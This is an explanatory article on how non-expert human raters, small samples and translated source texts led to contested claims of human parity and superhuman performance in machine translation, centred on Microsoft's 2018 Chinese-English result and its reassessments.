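# How non-expert ratings lead to false claims of superhuman performance by language models

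## What a claim of human parity rests on

Human parity means that a machine does a task as well as people do, and superhuman performance means that it does the task better. For open-ended text such as translations, summaries and stories, claims of either kind usually rest on scores that human raters give to machine and human output, so the result can depend on who the raters are.

In 2019 the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main public comparison of systems each year, reported that a Facebook system had matched a human translator at translating German news into English. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, asked three people to compare the machine and human translations of 317 sentences from that contest. Two were professional translators, and the third was a native English speaker with advanced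 German who did not translate for a living. The non-translator preferred the machine on 66% of the sentences and the human on 19%. The translators preferred the human, by 46% to 34% and by 57% to 35%. The same output therefore seemed superhuman to the non-translator but worse than human to both professionals. However, one non-translator is a very small sample, and the groups differed much less in the two other language pairs that Toral re-examined.

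### Why people have to judge

A Go program can be scored by whether it wins, and an image classifier by whether its labels match the answer key. Translation is harder to score because a news sentence has many correct translations, and nobody can list them all in advance. Researchers have long worked around this with automatic scores such as BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a human translation written for the test set, called the reference.

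BLEU becomes unreliable when translations approach human quality. WMT had two human translations of the German articles. When Toral computed BLEU with the first as the reference, the machine scored 35.9 and the second human translation 21.9. A BLEU ranking would have put the machine far ahead, although both professional translators preferred the human version. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), the Microsoft paper that claimed parity for that language pair, called comparison with references "nearly useless" for judging translations this good, which leaves human judgment as the basis for a parity claim.

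### Two definitions of parity

Hassan and colleagues offered two definitions. Under the first, a machine has reached human parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be equal in quality to a human's. Under the second, people score a machine's translations of a whole test set and the corresponding human translations, and the machine has reached parity if the scores show no statistically significant difference. The team chose the second as fairer and more principled because it relies on a standard statistical test instead of one person's verdict. Much of the later argument is about two assumptions the team stated for this definition: that people can measure translation quality by scoring one sentence at a time, and that the scoring is reliable.

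A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large, by convention less than 5% of the time. Toral's two translators, for instance, gave 544 verdicts that were not ties, and 325 of them favoured the human. With no real preference, the count would probably have been near 272, and chance would produce a gap that wide less than once in a thousand tries.

Under the second definition, researchers therefore report parity when their test finds no difference. The two translations may be equally good, or the ratings may have been too few or too noisy to show a difference. Toral points to the problem of too few ratings in one format tried at WMT, where raters gave each whole document a single score and so produced very little data.

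Hassan and colleagues cautioned that parity does not mean that the machine translates better than the human translators or makes no errors, and that a result on one test set may not carry over to other subjects or languages.

Toral's definition is stricter for superhuman performance than for parity, requiring the machine to perform significantly better than the human. Noise alone will seldom produce a significant difference, because the ratings have to favour one side consistently. But raters can consistently favour the wrong side. In the German case, the non-translator favoured the human in only 59 of 268 verdicts, a result well past the usual thresholds of significance.

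Some scholars reject the vocabulary altogether. Poibeau (2022), in *On “Human Parity” and “Super Human Performance” in Machine Translation Evaluation*, argues that human translation involves much more than automatic systems attempt, and that the parity results cover only a few languages, certain kinds of document and very literal translations. This is a fair objection to the headlines, but it matters less for the narrower question of whether a given score is correct. The two statistical definitions are precise enough for that question.

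### How raters score a translation

Since the 1990s, evaluators have judged translations on adequacy and fluency. Adequacy is how fully and correctly a translation carries the meaning of the source. Fluency is how natural and grammatical the text is, and a rater can judge it without seeing the source. A system can produce fluent English that has little to do with the original, so raters cannot tell which translation is better from fluency alone.

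In direct assessment, the method behind the Microsoft claim, a rater sees one translation at a time and scores it on a slider from 0 to 100. Hassan and colleagues showed raters the Chinese source and asked how accurately the English conveyed its meaning, so the raters had to be bilingual. Other evaluations replace the source with a reference translation, so someone who knows only English can rate the output, provided the reference is correct. Because some people score more harshly than others, researchers usually convert each score into a number of standard deviations above or below an average before combining the scores.

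In pairwise ranking, which Toral used, the rater sees competing translations side by side and picks the better one or calls a tie. This shows which translation wins but not by how much. The two methods tend to order systems in nearly the same way: Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, cite a correlation of at least 0.92. A switch from one to the other is thus unlikely to explain a reversed verdict by itself. (Newer methods, MQM and ESA, have raters mark the individual errors.)

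Researchers also check whether raters agree with one another. The common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Here P(A) is the share of items on which two raters agree, and P(E) is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is complete. If raters choose between "first is better", "second is better" and "tie", guessing yields agreement a third of the time, so two raters who agree on 58% of items have a kappa of about 0.37.

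Agreement between raters at WMT, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.26 to 0.40 between 2011 and 2014. In the German case, Toral's two translators agreed with each other at 0.32, but with the non-translator at only 0.107 and 0.125. Low agreement does not prove that raters are careless, since they may simply prefer different translations when both are good. But it is a warning sign, and scoring with a slider from 0 to 100 hides it because kappa needs categories. Toral and colleagues note that the Microsoft paper gave no agreement figures.

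### People on both sides of the comparison

Besides judging the output, people also produce the human baseline, the translation that the machine has to match. A weak baseline makes parity easy.

Toral's German data show that a finding of parity can depend on which human translation the machine is compared with. Two translators compared the machine's output with two human translations of the same articles. They preferred the first human translation to the machine's. In the comparison with the second, they preferred the machine by 40% to 39% and by 46% to 42%, differences well within chance.

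Professionals did not make every baseline, either. *Using Mechanical Turk to Build Machine Translation Evaluation Sets* (2014) reports that WMT has used a mix of professional and non-professional translators for its test sets. Hassan and colleagues found some reference translations to be of "remarkably poor quality" and blamed crowdsourcing, sometimes through translation agencies. They observed that many of the workers had only a rudimentary grasp of one of the two languages and often ran the text through an online translation system, perhaps tidying up the result. A system that ties with such a baseline has only matched the output of another machine, perhaps lightly edited. Hassan's team, at Microsoft, commissioned new translations for its own comparison.

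### How crowd workers became the usual judges

Researchers use non-expert raters mostly to save money. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) describes crowd workers as the typical judges in research for this reason. These workers are hired by the task through an online platform and don't need professional translation skills.

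*Fast, Cheap, and Creative* (Callison-Burch, 2009) repeated WMT's 2008 evaluation of 11 German-to-English systems on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers ranked five machine translations at a time, and five different workers ranked each set. Nearly 1,000 completed tasks cost only $9.75 in total. A single worker agreed with WMT's original judges on 41% of comparisons. Five workers voting together agreed with them on 53%, and the original judges agreed with one another on 58%. When Callison-Burch gave more weight to the more reliable workers, the five workers' combined vote agreed with the judges as often as the judges agreed with one another. The worker who completed the most tasks did barely better than chance, apparently by clicking at random.

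WMT's organisers were slower to rely on crowd workers. Their raters had mostly been the researchers who entered the contest, who slightly favoured their own systems even though they did not know which system had produced each sentence. The organisers added crowd workers in 2012 and 2013 but dropped them in 2014 because agreement was so poor for some languages.

In *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?* (2017), Graham, Baldwin and colleagues concluded that they can. They re-scored the Spanish–English systems of WMT 2012, in both directions, using direct assessment by crowd workers only. This cost about $40 per system for each direction and each quality rated (adequacy or fluency). The resulting ranking broadly matched the official one and separated the systems more sharply. That year WMT replaced ranking with direct assessment. By 2019 about two-thirds of its judgments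 came from crowd workers and the rest from machine translation researchers, with none from professional translators.

The method of Graham and colleagues depends on a filter for bad workers. They hid damaged copies among the real translations and threw out anyone who did not reliably mark the copies down. They damaged the copies for adequacy ratings by deleting a phrase, about a fifth of the words in a long sentence, and those for fluency ratings by repeating two words where they did not belong. Only 94 of the 319 people who rated adequacy from Spanish to English passed. Hassan and colleagues used damaged translations for the same purpose. Such a filter catches random clicking and inattention very well, but passing it is no evidence that a worker can tell the right legal term from one that merely sounds right.

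Both studies had crowd workers compare machine systems with one another, so neither tested a claim of human parity. The systems also dated from 2008 and 2012, when the output was much weaker, and Läubli and colleagues doubt that the findings carry over to later, better systems. They also point out that Callison-Burch's "experts" were computational linguists who build translation software, and that the official WMT 2012 results that Graham and colleagues matched came from researchers and crowd workers. Läubli and colleagues count both groups as non-experts and reserve the word expert for professional translators. By that definition, Callison-Burch's 2009 result shows that one kind of non-expert can stand in for another, which was enough for ranking the systems of the day.

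The systems behind the parity claims of 2018 to 2020 were neural networks built only to translate and trained on up to tens of millions of sentence pairs. One of their main advantages over older systems was greater fluency. Large language models, which can do many tasks besides translation, entered these comparisons later.

Evidence that crowds and professionals judge this kind of output differently predates the first of those claims. In 2017 Sheila Castilho and colleagues compared the two groups on machine translations into 11 languages, as part of TraMOOC, a European project to translate online courses. Moorkens and Georgakopoulou (2017) described the crowd's work while it was under way. Workers on the platform CrowdFlower first corrected the machine's translation, without seeing the other questions, which might have influenced them. They then rated fluency and adequacy and marked errors,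 and test questions checked their accuracy. Läubli and colleagues and Toral and colleagues both report that, in all 11 languages, the crowd workers gave the machine higher scores than the professional translators did and corrected very little.

Castilho and colleagues attribute this to a lack of skill. People without training in translation may not notice the subtle differences that make one version more suitable than another, and they tend to accept a sentence as it stands when it is hard to repair. Pay could also contribute. Workers paid by the task earn less if they spend time editing, and they may feel awkward about giving a low score to a sentence they just left unchanged. The comparison cannot fully separate the two explanations, although either would lead crowd workers to score machine translations too generously. Whether this biases a comparison between machine and human translation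 depends on how generously the same raters score the human translation.

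## How missed errors turn a human lead into a tie or a machine win

Generous scoring distorts a comparison when raters miss more errors in the machine's text than in the human's. A simple example with invented numbers illustrates this.

### A rater who misses errors

Suppose that a human translation has, per sentence, an average of 0.5 meaning errors and 0.5 points of awkwardness that any reader can see. The machine translation has 1.0 meaning errors but reads more smoothly, with only 0.3 points of awkwardness. Each meaning error that a rater notices costs one point. If the rater notices all the awkwardness but only a share d of the meaning errors, the average penalties are:

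human = 0.5d + 0.5

machine = 1.0d + 0.3

The lower penalty wins.

| Share of meaning errors noticed (d) | Human penalty | Machine penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.30 | human ahead by 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.20 | human ahead by 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.90 | human ahead by 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | tie |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.60 | machine ahead by 0.05 |

Every row uses the same translations with a different rater. The ranking reverses at d = 0.4, which is the machine's advantage in smoothness (0.2) divided by its extra meaning errors (0.5). Without the smoothness advantage, missed errors could shrink the human lead but not reverse it.

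The same arithmetic explains why crowd workers could rank the much weaker systems of 2008 and 2012. If the machine has 3.0 meaning errors and 2.0 points of awkwardness, the human wins at any value of d, including zero. Awkwardness was also a fair guide to mistranslation in those years. WMT's organisers concluded in 2016 that fluency scores correlated highly with adequacy scores (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021, *Experts, Errors, and Context*).

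Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in human and machine translations from WMT 2020. Most major errors counted for 5 points and most minor ones for 1. From English to German, the machines lost 4.3 times as many points to mistranslation as the human translators did, and about twice as many to awkward style and to grammar. Ignoring every accuracy error, including mistranslations, would still leave the humans ahead, but it would cut their lead from 1.58 points per sentence to 0.54.

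The Chinese-to-English results fit the model more closely. WeChat's system lost 3.66 points per sentence to accuracy errors, compared with 2.44 for the human translators, but it lost slightly fewer points to fluency errors (0.52 compared with 0.54). A rater who judged only fluency would have had no reason to prefer the human translations.

Raters can also penalise things that are not errors. Linguists produced one of the study's German translations by rewording an existing one as freely as they could. WMT's raters, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked it last of ten. The professionals who marked errors ranked it third, ahead of every machine. Freitag and colleagues attribute the low ranking to a preference for literal translations, which are easier to rate.

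The value of d depends on the task and the rater. *Style Over Substance* (2023) suggests that d can be very low for answers written by language models. In that study, crowd workers compared answers with and without factual errors, and the resulting scores were so close that the workers had evidently done little fact-checking. Experts checked more diligently, though still imperfectly.

Raters may also miss a larger share of the errors in one text than in the other. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) hypothesised in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that people are more likely to believe a statement when it sounds confident, or when complex language makes the writer seem knowledgeable. If smooth prose has a similar effect, raters might catch half of the human's meaning errors but only 40% of the machine's. The penalties in the model would then be 0.75 for the human and 0.70 for the machine,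 and the machine would win even though raters missed no more than 60% of the errors in either text.

### Noise and shared bias

Individual ratings also vary at random, because raters get tired, interpret the scale differently or happen to see an easy sentence. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. With n independent ratings per system, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2/n). The difference counts as significant at the usual 5% level if z, the difference divided by its standard error, is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

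At d = 0.3, the machine has a false lead of 0.05 points. With 1,000 ratings per system, the standard error is about 0.045 and z is about 1.1, so the researchers find no significant difference and report human parity. With 10,000 ratings, the standard error falls to 0.014 and z rises to 3.5, so they report superhuman performance, which is further from the truth than parity.

Professionals can also produce a false tie if they give too few ratings. At d = 0.9 the human leads by 0.25 points, but with 100 ratings per system z is only about 1.8, and the experiment would detect the lead about 42% of the time. More ratings help in this case. With 1,000 per system, z is about 5.6.

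Noise alone can therefore make a human lead look like a tie, but it rarely produces a significant win for the machine. In the professionals' small experiment, the chance of such a win is about one in 10,000. The chance is higher when the true difference is tiny, but even between two equal systems it is only 2.5%. For the worse translation to win reliably, raters must share a bias.

Averaging scores from more raters cancels out their random mistakes but not the ones they share. If all the raters overlook the same mistranslations, standardizing each rater's scores doesn't correct for the missed errors, and high agreement between them doesn't mean the scores are right.

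A tie is also likely with a wide range of middling raters. With 1,000 ratings per system, the expected difference is not statistically significant for any d between about 0.23 and 0.57. Some of these raters slightly favour the human and others slightly favour the machine, but readers could not tell which from a claim of parity.

### Why a tie does not show equality

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers conventionally aim for at least 80%. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) describe a population in which 65% of people prefer one of two systems. A sample of 100 people will show a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 will do so only about 30% of the time.

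Closer contests need many more judgments. If raters truly prefer the human translation by 55 to 45, the number of non-tied verdicts needed for 80% power is approximately:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.497) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

The 0.05 is the difference between 55% and 50%. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The standard deviation of a single verdict is 0.5 under an even split and 0.497 under a 55–45 split.

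Microsoft's 2018 data contain almost exactly this case. In *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019) looked at the 92 sentences originally written in Chinese. The human translation scored higher than Microsoft's system on 51 of them (55.4%) and lower on the other 41. With so few sentences, a test that counts each one as a single verdict would detect a true 55–45 preference only about 15% of the time.

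Microsoft had collected 828 ratings of each system on those 92 sentences. Rating a sentence nine times gives a better estimate of how good that translation is, but little information about how the system would do on other sentences. Graham, Haddow and Koehn therefore recommend using the number of distinct sentences as the sample size.

In a later version of the work, *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020) hired workers on Mechanical Turk to score Microsoft's system and the human translation again, and kept only the workers who passed quality checks. When the workers scored about 900 sentences per side in their original order, the human translation led by 80.3 to 76.5, a significant difference. The workers also scored whole documents, about 110 per side. The human translation led by 78.9 to 76.0, but this difference was not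 significant, so a team that had collected only the document scores could have claimed parity.

This experiment also suggests that crowd workers don't always miss too many errors to see a human lead. These workers were above the model's flip point, but whether their preference showed up in the results still depended on the sample size.

Card and colleagues surveyed human evaluations in 41 papers from EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language technology. Of these experiments, 69% used 100 texts or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per text. With the variability typical of the datasets they examined, 100 texts rated by three workers would give less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true difference between systems was less than a fifth of the rating scale. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) adds that better systems require more judgments, because their texts differ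 less often and in subtler ways.

Most of those experiments compared a new system with an older one, and low power made it harder to show an improvement. A team that wants to show parity has the opposite incentive, since a small experiment makes that result more likely.

### Testing for equivalence

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a better way to argue that two things are about equally good. The method comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Researchers first decide how large a difference would matter, and this becomes the margin. They then run two one-sided tests. For translation, they would test whether a machine deficit as large as the margin can be ruled out, and then whether a machine lead that large can be. If both can, the researchers can call the systems equivalent within that margin. In practice,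 the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely inside the margin.

Suppose the margin in the model is 0.1 points. For the raters with d = 0.3 and 1,000 ratings per system, the confidence interval runs from a human lead of about 0.02 to a machine lead of about 0.12. The result is undetermined because the data neither establish a difference nor rule out one large enough to matter. Under Microsoft's definition, the same data would count as human parity.

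Equivalence tests need large samples when the margin is narrow. Lakens calculates that a margin of 0.1 standard deviations requires 1,713 observations per group for 80% power, assuming the true difference is zero. A margin of 0.5 standard deviations requires only 70, but it also counts much larger differences as equivalent.

The choice of margin can determine whether two systems count as equivalent, so researchers should make it before they see the data. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 percentage points to compare models' accuracy in the two languages. Four models' accuracy differed significantly between the languages, by up to 4.8 points, but still counted as equivalent. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set a stricter margin of 5 points in advance. One setup passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2 but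 would have needed a margin of 7 points to pass against Claude Opus 4.6, so the paper reports only near-parity with that model.

An equivalence test has an upper limit as well as a lower one, so a machine that is clearly better than a person is supposed to fail it. Showing only that a machine is no worse than a person requires a non-inferiority test, which drops the upper limit. In simulations for *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a model can stand in for human annotators, the equivalence rule cut the pass rate of better-than-human models from 98% to 3%. It also needed substantially more items.

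Neither test corrects for biased raters. With 10,000 ratings per system at d = 0.3, the confidence interval for the machine's lead runs from about 0.03 to about 0.07 points. The systems pass the test for equivalence within 0.1 points, although a rater who caught every error would put the human ahead by 0.30.

### What quality checks catch

The usual check with damaged translations measures only whether workers notice the kind of damage the researchers inserted. A worker who spots 95% of missing phrases but only 30% of wrong terms will easily pass a check based on missing phrases. If most errors in the real translations are subtle ones like wrong terms, that worker's detection rate d on them will be about 0.3.

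Removing careless workers can even strengthen a false result. Workers who click at random pull the average scores for human and machine text together, so removing them widens the gap created by the remaining workers' shared preference.

Even after the WMT 2020 organisers removed ratings from untrustworthy workers, the crowd ranked a professional human translation from Chinese last of nine entries. When Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors, the same translation came second of ten, behind only the other human translation. The two groups differed in method as well as skill, since the crowd workers compared each entry with a reference translation and the professionals compared it with the Chinese original.

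*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tests more directly whether stricter screening helps, though on a different task. People and language models labelled texts from 14 published political science studies, using the same written rules. A typical question was whether a speech presented climate change as a security issue. The three authors, all PhD students with training in political science, labelled 100 texts per study, as did 13 language models. 165 crowd workers labelled a selection of 20 texts per study, and each worker was assigned to one set.

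The workers had already passed attention and bot checks. Their labels matched the authors' 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common labels. Agreement stayed at 65% after dropping workers who had given the same answer to every text, and then those with suspicious scores on a bot test.

This doesn't prove that the remaining problem was a lack of knowledge. Workers who knew more about politics or had more education did not reliably do better once the researchers allowed for differences between tasks. Nakamura and colleagues take this as a sign that the text and the labelling rules matter more than who the worker is. But with only about 11 workers per task, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and general education is only a rough measure of the skill a particular task requires.

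### Experts disagree too

Nakamura and colleagues also recruited five subject specialists with PhDs, two for one of the 14 studies and three for another. Each specialist labelled 20 texts, 10 on which the language models' labels had mostly agreed and 10 on which they had differed most. The table gives the share of identical labels within each group.

| Group | Texts on which models agreed | Texts on which models were divided |
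|---|---|---|
| Subject specialists | 93% | 60% |
| PhD students (the authors) | 93% | 60% |
| Language models | 99% | 57% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

How the researchers chose the texts partly explains the models' figures but not the specialists', whose agreement fell from 93% to 60%, not far above chance. Attentive non-specialists agreed with one another exactly as often as the specialists did. On the easier texts, they also matched the specialists 90% of the time, compared with 68% for the crowd workers.

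These percentages are rough because they come from only five specialists and 40 texts. The written rules also told everyone what to look for, whereas judging a translation requires knowledge of both languages. The study is therefore weak evidence that attentive amateurs can replace translators, though it does give reason to doubt a single expert's verdict on a hard case. Better instructions can help. When the authors rewrote the rules for one study, their chance-corrected agreement with one another rose from 0.27 to 0.64.

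Professional translators also differ in how harshly they rate. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, six professionals rated translations for each language pair. Their average penalties ranged from 15% below the mean to 23% above it for English to German, and from 29% below to 26% above for Chinese to English. Each rater scored all ten translations of each document they rated, so a harsh rater was harsh to every system and had little effect on their ranking. Using several experts per text reduces the remaining noise, but experts may share biases, such as attachment to professional conventions that few readers care about.

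Ordinary readers are the right judges for some questions, such as which mistakes bother people. *Some Grammatical Errors are Frequent, Others are Important* (2022) had crowd workers, all native English speakers in the United States, rate from 1 to 100 how much the mistakes in a text bothered them. Because the study was measuring their reactions, a grammarian's opinion would have been a poor substitute.

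The same applies to whether people enjoy a translated novel or find subtitles easy to follow, but not to whether the translation is correct. A patient may prefer the smoother of two translated medicine leaflets without knowing that it gives the wrong dose.

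## Microsoft's 2018 claim for Chinese to English news

On 14 March 2018, Microsoft announced that its researchers believed they had built the first system to translate news sentences from Chinese into English as well as a person. Xuedong Huang, who led the company's speech and translation work, called human parity "a dream that all of us have had". His colleagues Arul Menezes and Ming Zhou were more cautious. Menezes described the test as a best case, with plenty of training data and stories that use everyday vocabulary, and Zhou said the system had yet to be tested on real-time news.

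The 2018 system is long out of date. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) reports that some people now claim "layman human parity" for machine translation between widely used languages. But the 2018 claim is still useful to study because Hassan and colleagues published the translations and every individual rating, and three other teams then had new raters judge the same translations under different conditions.

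### The test and its result

Hassan and colleagues used the 2,001 Chinese sentences of WMT's 2017 news test. Their best entry, Combo-6, combined nine neural systems. Each system produced eight English versions of a sentence, and a scoring step chose among them. All nine translated one sentence at a time, without access to the rest of the article.

The team commissioned a new human translation and told the translators not to use online translation tools. It also included in the comparison a version of Google Translate's output that people had corrected, WMT's reference translation, and several other machine systems, including Sogou, the winner of the 2017 contest.

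Fifteen bilingual crowd workers took part in each round of scoring, for about two hours each. They saw single sentences in random order and scored them by direct assessment. The main result combined three rounds on the same sentences.

| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Combo-6 | 69.0 |
| New human translation | 68.5 |
| Google Translate, corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Sogou | 62.3 |
| WMT's human reference | 62.1 |
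| Microsoft's public service | 56.0 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

Microsoft's team claimed human parity because its Combo-6 system did not differ significantly from the new human translation. Combo-6 was also significantly better than WMT's reference translation, which the team regarded as the work of non-professional crowd workers. Whether the same output counted as at parity or superhuman therefore depended on which human translation it was compared with. Even Sogou's system, which nobody had presented as equal to a human translator, tied with WMT's reference.

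Three further rounds used new sentences. The human translation scored higher than Combo-6 in all three, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The team did not pool these rounds because it thought mixing different sentences might distort the standardized scores.

Microsoft called the judges "bilingual language consultants" in its announcement but crowd workers in its research paper. Toral and colleagues point out that the paper gives no details of how the company selected the workers or how well they knew the two languages.

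### Source texts that were translations themselves

Only about half of the Chinese test sentences came from Chinese newspapers. The other half began as English news, which WMT had paid people to translate into Chinese. This let the organisers test both directions at no extra cost, but it meant Microsoft's system and its human translators were often translating translated Chinese back into English.

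One such sentence was originally "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover", where DTLA is downtown Los Angeles. The Chinese version had a grammatical error that implied the loft was doing the makeover. Microsoft's human translator produced "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA". Combo-6 produced "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover", which is closer to the original. Toral and colleagues showed the two versions to two professional translators, and both preferred the machine's.

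Translated text also tends to be simpler and less varied than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. Toral and colleagues measured variety by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. In samples of equal length, the ratio was 0.193 for the original Chinese and 0.171 for the translated Chinese. Microsoft's training method may also have helped the nine systems with translated Chinese, because they learned partly from English text that another system had translated into Chinese.

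Graham, Haddow and Koehn split the scores behind Microsoft's main result by the original language of the sentence.

| Original language | Sentences | Human | Combo-6 | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 | no |
| English | 89 | 70.0 | 73.8 | yes |
| Both together | 181 | 68.5 | 69.0 | no |

The parity result was thus an average of a human lead on original Chinese and a machine lead on translated Chinese. The same crowd workers scored both halves by the same method, so a lack of skill cannot by itself explain why humans led on one half and the machine on the other. The halves contain different sentences, and one could have had harder topics, but WMT had picked the articles at random in both languages.

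Toral and colleagues analysed the ratings from all of Microsoft's rounds together, which covered more sentences than the main result. Their statistical model accounted for sentence length, differences between sentences, and how harshly or generously each worker scored. On text originally written in Chinese, Microsoft's crowd workers rated the human translation about 5 points out of 100 higher than the machine translation, even though they judged sentences in isolation. The difference narrowly missed significance in a model of all the ratings (p = 0.06) but was significant in a model of the originally Chinese text alone.

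Combo-6 scored more than 6 points higher on the translated Chinese than on the original Chinese, and Google's system scored more than 10 points higher. The human translation scored only slightly higher.

The same pattern appeared in WMT's 2017 and 2018 contests. Graham and colleagues found that almost every system scored higher on source texts that were themselves translations. The average gain was smallest for Russian to English, at 1.7 points, and largest for English to Latvian, at 18 points. Because nearly all the systems benefited, their rankings against one another hardly changed in most cases, but the effect matters much more when a system is compared with a person.

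### Professional translators and researchers as raters

Toral and colleagues also tested whether the raters' translation skill affected the result. Two professional translators and three non-experts ranked the human translation, Combo-6 and Google Translate from best to worst. The non-experts were language-technology researchers who spoke native Chinese and advanced English but had no translation qualifications. All five raters saw the sentences in their original order, with the Chinese sentences immediately before and after each one.

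The comparison between the groups covers 299 sentences originally written in Chinese, taken from 41 articles. Toral and colleagues converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method first developed to rate video-game players from their match results. A higher score is better, but the units have no simple meaning.

| Raters | Human | Combo-6 | Google | Human lead over Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
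| Two translators | 2.247 | 1.197 | −3.461 | 1.050 (significant) |
| Three researchers | 1.324 | 0.940 | −2.268 | 0.384 (not significant) |

Under Microsoft's definition, the researchers' rankings would count as human parity, but the translators' would not. The researchers compared the human translation with Combo-6 about 700 times and the translators did so about 600 times, so the difference is not due to the researchers making fewer comparisons.

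The researchers also agreed with each other less than the translators did. On the 18 articles that all five people rated, the translators had a kappa of 0.254, while the researchers averaged 0.13. One researcher stopped after those 18 articles. The two who finished had a kappa of 0.196 over the whole set, compared with 0.265 for the translators, so the difference in consistency may be smaller than the 18-article figures indicate.

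The human lead over Combo-6 was almost two-thirds smaller in the researchers' rankings than in the translators', while the gap between Combo-6 and Google was only about a third smaller, at 3.2 points instead of 4.7. Inconsistent ranking would have narrowed both gaps, but the larger drop in the human lead fits the idea that the researchers missed subtle errors in particular. TrueSkill scores allow only a rough comparison of this kind.

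Toral and colleagues conclude that non-experts are more tolerant of machine errors. One of their examples suggests that non-experts are more tolerant of human errors too. In a sentence about a talk on the Los Angeles Central Library, the human translation misspelled the city as "Los Angles" and left out the words for "downtown" and "history". Both translators ranked it below Combo-6's version, but two of the three researchers ranked the two versions as equal. Raters who overlook errors in both translations will tend to report ties, even when one translation is better.

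The experiment is weak evidence about raters in general, mainly because it had only five. The groups also differed in more than translation skill. All three researchers were native Chinese speakers, whereas one of the two translators was a native English speaker and may have been quicker to notice clumsy English. Toral and colleagues tested the human lead within each group but not whether the two groups differed significantly. Graham and colleagues add that TrueSkill is designed to rank systems from as few judgments as possible, so its results may not match those of a standard significance test.

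The experiment also included no crowd workers, whose ratings had produced Microsoft's result. Toral and colleagues chose researchers because many of WMT's raters were researchers, and they left open whether this choice affected the outcome. The researchers may well have been more careful than crowd workers, or more used to the typical faults of machine output.

### Single sentences and whole articles

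Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, compared Combo-6 with Microsoft's new human translation, both in isolated sentences and in whole articles. All the source texts were originally written in Chinese. The raters were all professional translators, with 13.7 years of experience on average. Four saw the Chinese source and chose the translation that better expressed its meaning (adequacy). Another four saw only the English and chose the better text (fluency).

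| Question | Text shown | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% | no |
| Adequacy | article | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% | yes |
| Fluency | sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% | yes |
| Fluency | article | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% | yes |

When the professionals judged the meaning of isolated sentences, they found no significant difference between the human and machine translations, as Microsoft's crowd workers had. If anything, they favoured the machine translation. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the human translation. If every verdict were independent, a shift this large between sentences and articles would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

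The figures for isolated sentences come from two translators. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk left out two others because they had also rated some of the articles their sentences came from. With all four included, the result is still a tie, but the slight preference for the machine disappears, with 184 verdicts for the human and 179 for the machine. The first two translators also shifted towards the human translation when they rated whole articles, choosing it 49 times and the machine's 36 times.

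The article result is also uncertain. Graham and colleagues criticise both this test and Microsoft's for counting repeated ratings of the same text as separate evidence. They also criticise the small number of articles in this test, but that made a human lead harder to detect, so it is no reason to dismiss the lead that appeared.

These professionals often disagreed, too. Their kappa for adequacy was 0.14 on sentences and 0.13 on articles, about the same as for the researchers in the experiment by Toral and colleagues. They almost always rejected the scrambled translations that Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had hidden among the real ones, so they were not careless. But the two translations were close in quality, and the translators had no instructions on how to weigh one kind of error against another.

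The fluency results surprised Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, who had expected the machine to do well on fluency. One explanation they offer is that most of the adequacy raters were native speakers of Chinese and may have favoured the machine's more literal translations. If the human translation was both more fluent and more accurate, missed errors could have narrowed its lead in this case but not put the machine ahead.

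### How context exposes an error

In their joint 2020 paper, Läubli and colleagues give an example from an article about a festival in Hong Kong's Victoria Park. The Chinese text uses the same name for the festival in two consecutive sentences. The human translator wrote "2016 Ullam Cultural Festival" both times. Combo-6 wrote "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the first sentence and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the second. "Python" is a mistranslation, since Ullambana is a Buddhist festival for the dead.

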